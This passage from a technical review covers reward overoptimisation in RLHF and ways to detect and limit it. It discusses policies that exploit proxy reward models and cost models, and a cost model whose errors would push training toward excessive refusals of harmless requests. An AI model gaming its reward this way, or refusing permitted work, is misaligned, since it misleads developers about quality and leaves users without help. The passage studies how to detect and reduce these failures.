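One remedy is to retrain the reward model regularly on the policy's latest responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Wolf and colleagues trained a new proxy reward model on the comparisons, then trained a small policy against it.

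In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats. With retraining, it stayed positive at high KL if each round restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, but there was little further improvement after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every version of the procedure tested.

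The best results came from training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Restarting the policy each round also mattered, because a policy that continued from the end of the previous round did not recover from early overoptimisation, and its average gold score was no higher than zero in the last two rounds. A developer who finds that a score has stopped tracking quality should therefore be wary of continuing from the same checkpoint, even with a better reward model. The proxies had only 70 or 160 million parameters, and the larger ones did better, so the remaining gap could be smaller with models of a more typical size.

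Average scores can also understate the mismatch between proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues put both scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, including the last, the distributions moved apart again at high KL.

### Constrained PPO with a learned reward

Instead of retraining a reward model, a developer can hold its score at the proxy point, as Moskovitz and colleagues did with METEOR and intent. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reran their best method, ξ-PPO, with a learned reward, as a baseline for a new method called BSPO. The policy was Alpaca-7B, the gold reward model had 8 billion parameters, and the three proxy reward models had between 774 million and 2.7 billion.

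The researchers estimated the proxy point from several unconstrained PPO runs and used the most conservative estimate as the threshold.

The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change. The researchers conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to set a threshold for where overoptimisation begins. The constrained runs also had the most erratic response lengths of the methods compared.

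This can happen because very different policies can have the same average proxy score. The threshold came from unconstrained runs, and a constrained run may reach the same score with different kinds of responses. In theory, only one policy meets the target exactly while staying as close as possible to the starting model. A gold score that keeps changing therefore also suggests that training had not settled, and the researchers mention the instability of Lagrangian methods. They had also replaced the function that squashes the multipliers with a cut-off, so this was not an exact replication. The result is a good reason to keep measuring quality after setting a threshold, but it doesn't show that Moskovitz and colleagues' approach can't work with learned rewards.

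The same experiments suggest that the mismatch arises at least partly because reward models are unreliable on responses unlike their training data. The researchers trained each proxy to predict both the reward and the next token in that data. They call a response unsupported if it contains a token to which the proxy assigns almost no probability. In three ordinary PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving supported responses, but on 58% to 62% of those involving unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

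Counting unsupported tokens is therefore a useful warning sign that takes little compute and doesn't require a gold model. BSPO discourages the policy from using these tokens, and it achieved the highest gold score with all three proxies. However, because BSPO's training lowers the count directly, the count is no longer an independent warning sign for policies trained this way.

### Tests of Safe RLHF's cost model

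A score can also be a poor measure from the start. Pandit and colleagues, who propose an alternative called CS-RLHF (certifiable safe RLHF), give examples of Safe RLHF's cost model reacting to alarming words. On a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the dividing line between safe and unsafe, the model gave 0.70 to a reply that refused to explain social engineering and called it dangerous and unethical. It gave 0.59 to a list of ways to kill time at an airport, such as reading and people-watching.

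Pandit and colleagues compared this model with their own in three larger tests. The first used 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF dataset, 466 of them labeled safe. For this test, they trained their model on data from the same source. In the other two, people judged the answers that each cost model passed.

| Answers tested | Cost model | Passed as safe | Harmful answers among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
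| 1,000 from the Safe RLHF dataset | Safe RLHF | 44 | 0 |
| 1,000 from the Safe RLHF dataset | CS-RLHF | 452 | 8 |
| 1,000 by the Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 |
| 1,000 by the Safe RLHF policy | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 |
| 1,000 by the CS-RLHF policy | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 |
| 1,000 by the CS-RLHF policy | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 |

In these tests, Safe RLHF's cost model erred mainly by flagging safe answers, including 422 of the 466 in the first test. Harmful answers made up 8.5% and 5.7% of those it passed in the other two tests, slightly less than the 9.2% and 6.2% for the CS-RLHF model. A policy that met a strict threshold on such a score would probably be too cautious rather than unsafe.

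XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts, gave a similar result. The old cost model correctly classified the Safe RLHF policy's replies to only 18 of the harmless prompts and 14 of the harmful ones, compared with 225 and 187 for the new model. Many of the old model's errors on harmful prompts were presumably refusals that it flagged as harmful. In one published example, it gave a score of 0.985 to a refusal to help with a murder.

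But the old cost model may be less faulty than these figures suggest. In the first test, it classified only 57.8% of the answers correctly, whereas Dai and colleagues reported 95.6% in their first round and about 85% later. Peng and colleagues found that it passed more than 90% of a Safe RLHF policy's answers on another set of prompts, compared with 9.4% here. Different prompts could explain the second discrepancy. The first is harder to explain, but might come from differences in how the two groups formatted the text or set the cut-off.

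Pandit and colleagues blame the way comparisons outnumber safety labels. Five responses to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs, and in their worked example this is enough to push a safe response's cost above zero. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both labels with every comparison, so labels and comparisons grow together. Suppose one safe response has a cost of −0.9 and crowdworkers judge a second safe response more harmful. With one label term for each comparison, the best cost $C_2$ for the second response satisfies

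$$\sigma(C_2) = 1 - \sigma(C_2 + 0.9), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_2 = -0.45.$$

The second response still counts as safe, however many times the comparison appears in the data. The worked example therefore doesn't explain the test results, and the cause may lie in the training data or in how well the model generalises.

### What "certifiable" covers

Pandit and colleagues trained the CS-RLHF cost model on labels alone, by retraining the last six layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They count any information that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intention. The model outputs a probability, so its score has no arbitrary zero.

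They also replace the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty. For a limit $b$ on expected cost, training maximises

$$J_0(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C] - b\big),$$

with $\lambda = 20$ in the main experiments. The penalty depends on the average cost, so very safe answers can still offset harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the method enforces safety in expectation and not for each answer.

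Their theorem limits how far the best policy under this objective can exceed the limit. Call that policy $\hat\pi$, its violation $v$, and the best feasible policy $\pi^*$. The penalised score of $\hat\pi$ is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, which has no penalty. If all rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, then

$$\lambda v \le J_0(\hat\pi) - J_0(\pi^*) \le 2R_{\max}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{\lambda}.$$

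The published bound is half as large because the proof assumes that $\pi^*$ has a non-negative expected reward. With rewards between −10 and 10 and $\lambda = 20$, the corrected bound permits a violation of 1, which is the whole range of the cost. Reducing the permitted violation to 0.01 would require a $\lambda$ of 2,000. Pandit and colleagues found that even a $\lambda$ of 30 made the answers much less helpful.

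The limit is also unclear. The listed settings are −0.4 and −0.5, which no policy can meet because the cost is between 0 and 1. Taken literally, they would keep the penalty on at all times and turn the method into an ordinary weighted sum of reward and cost. Pandit and colleagues may instead be following Dai and colleagues, who write the limit with its sign reversed. The limits would then be 0.4 and 0.5, which are loose, since a policy could meet a limit of 0.4 even if 40% of its answers had a cost of 1.

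So "certifiable" applies to the average learned cost of a perfectly optimized policy. It doesn't mean that the policy training produces has been tested, or that the harm people would find is limited.

The trained policy nevertheless did well in practice. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, people judged 17 of its answers unsafe, compared with 86 for Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues also publish two of their policy's harmful answers to other prompts, with costs of 0.92 and 0.89. The cost model flagged both as harmful, so better training against the same score might have prevented them, but it would not prevent the 56 harmful answers in the table that the cost model missed.

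### A second scorer

The easiest outside check is to score the answers with a model that wasn't used in training. Pandit and colleagues did this with WildGuard, a safety classifier, after training policies with each combination of cost model and training method. The table gives the share of JailbreakBench answers that WildGuard judged safe.

| Cost model | Training method | Safe according to people | Safe according to WildGuard |
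|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 93.5% |

People and WildGuard ranked the four policies in the same order, which is good evidence that the improvement isn't just an artefact of the CS-RLHF cost model. Changing only the cost model raised the share of answers that people judged safe by 14 points, so the choice of score matters as well as the training method. WildGuard's judgements of individual answers may still differ from people's, even though the totals are similar.

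A second scorer requires one extra model run per answer. It is useful only if its errors differ from those of the training score, and changing the random seed may not be enough. In the experiments with BSPO, policies still overoptimised against groups of four reward models that differed only in their seeds. A scorer trained by different people on different data is a safer choice.

### Human ratings at intervals

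Human ratings measure harm or quality more directly, but they cost much more. With the invented example's numbers, judging 400 answers at each of ten checkpoints would take 4,000 judgements and estimate each harm rate to within about 2 points. Combining the ratings with a cost model's scores, as in that example, gives a more precise estimate from the same number of judgements. Raters also disagree, as the crowdworkers in Safe RLHF often did, so a developer needs to write clear instructions and have several people rate some of the answers.

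The timing of the checks matters because overoptimisation can appear late. The BSPO paper reports a test of ordinary PPO that used GPT-4o as a substitute for human judges. The learned reward rose throughout, but the policy's win rate against the starting model was 50.8% after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158. A single check halfway through would have missed the decline. It would take about 680 comparisons to show, at 95% confidence, that a win rate of 46.8% is really below 50%.

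### Rules and model judges

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski et al., 2024) puts such checks inside training. Its method, constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), was developed at Meta and uses two kinds of judges. Rule-based judges match text or run code to check things like length, required keywords and the answers to maths problems. Language-model judges check for unsafe answers, factual errors and needless refusals. In one version of CGPO, a response that fails any judge earns a reward of zero, so a high score from the reward model can't make up for the failure.

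Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five kinds of task. Results on two coding benchmarks dropped sharply late in training with ordinary PPO but kept improving with CGPO. This suggests that CGPO's judges prevented a failure that the reward model did not detect, although CGPO also used different optimizers and separate settings for each task.

CGPO also replaces the raw reward for a response $y$ with $\sigma(R(y, x) - R(\bar y, x))$, where $\bar y$ is a baseline response to the same prompt $x$. The subtraction cancels the arbitrary offset of a reward model trained on comparisons, so a threshold on this score has a stable meaning. But if the reward model ranks bad answers above good ones, the new score will too.

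Rules usually take little compute and give consistent results, but they cover only what a program can check. A policy can also satisfy some rules without improving its answer, for example by padding it to reach a minimum length. Model judges cover more, but each one adds a model run per response and makes mistakes. Once a judge's scores affect training, the policy can learn to exploit those mistakes. The coding benchmarks were informative partly because they were not part of the reward that PPO was maximising.

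### When an outside check becomes a target

Using a second scorer to choose a checkpoint has a milder version of the same effect. The choice favours policies that the scorer overrates, and the formula from Gao and colleagues shows by how much. Suppose the true quality of a run's checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the scorer's error for each checkpoint has a standard deviation of 0.2. The real share of the winner's apparent lead is then, on average,

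$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 20\%.$$

Testing on new prompts removes the part of the winning checkpoint's lead that comes from sampling luck, but not the part that comes from scorer error, because the scorer will overrate the same policy again. The problem is greatest when the checkpoints are similar in quality, as they often are late in a run.

A developer who uses one scorer for training and another for choosing a checkpoint needs a third measure for the final held-out test. If the developer can afford only one round of human ratings, it is best saved for this test, so that the ratings stay independent of both scorers.
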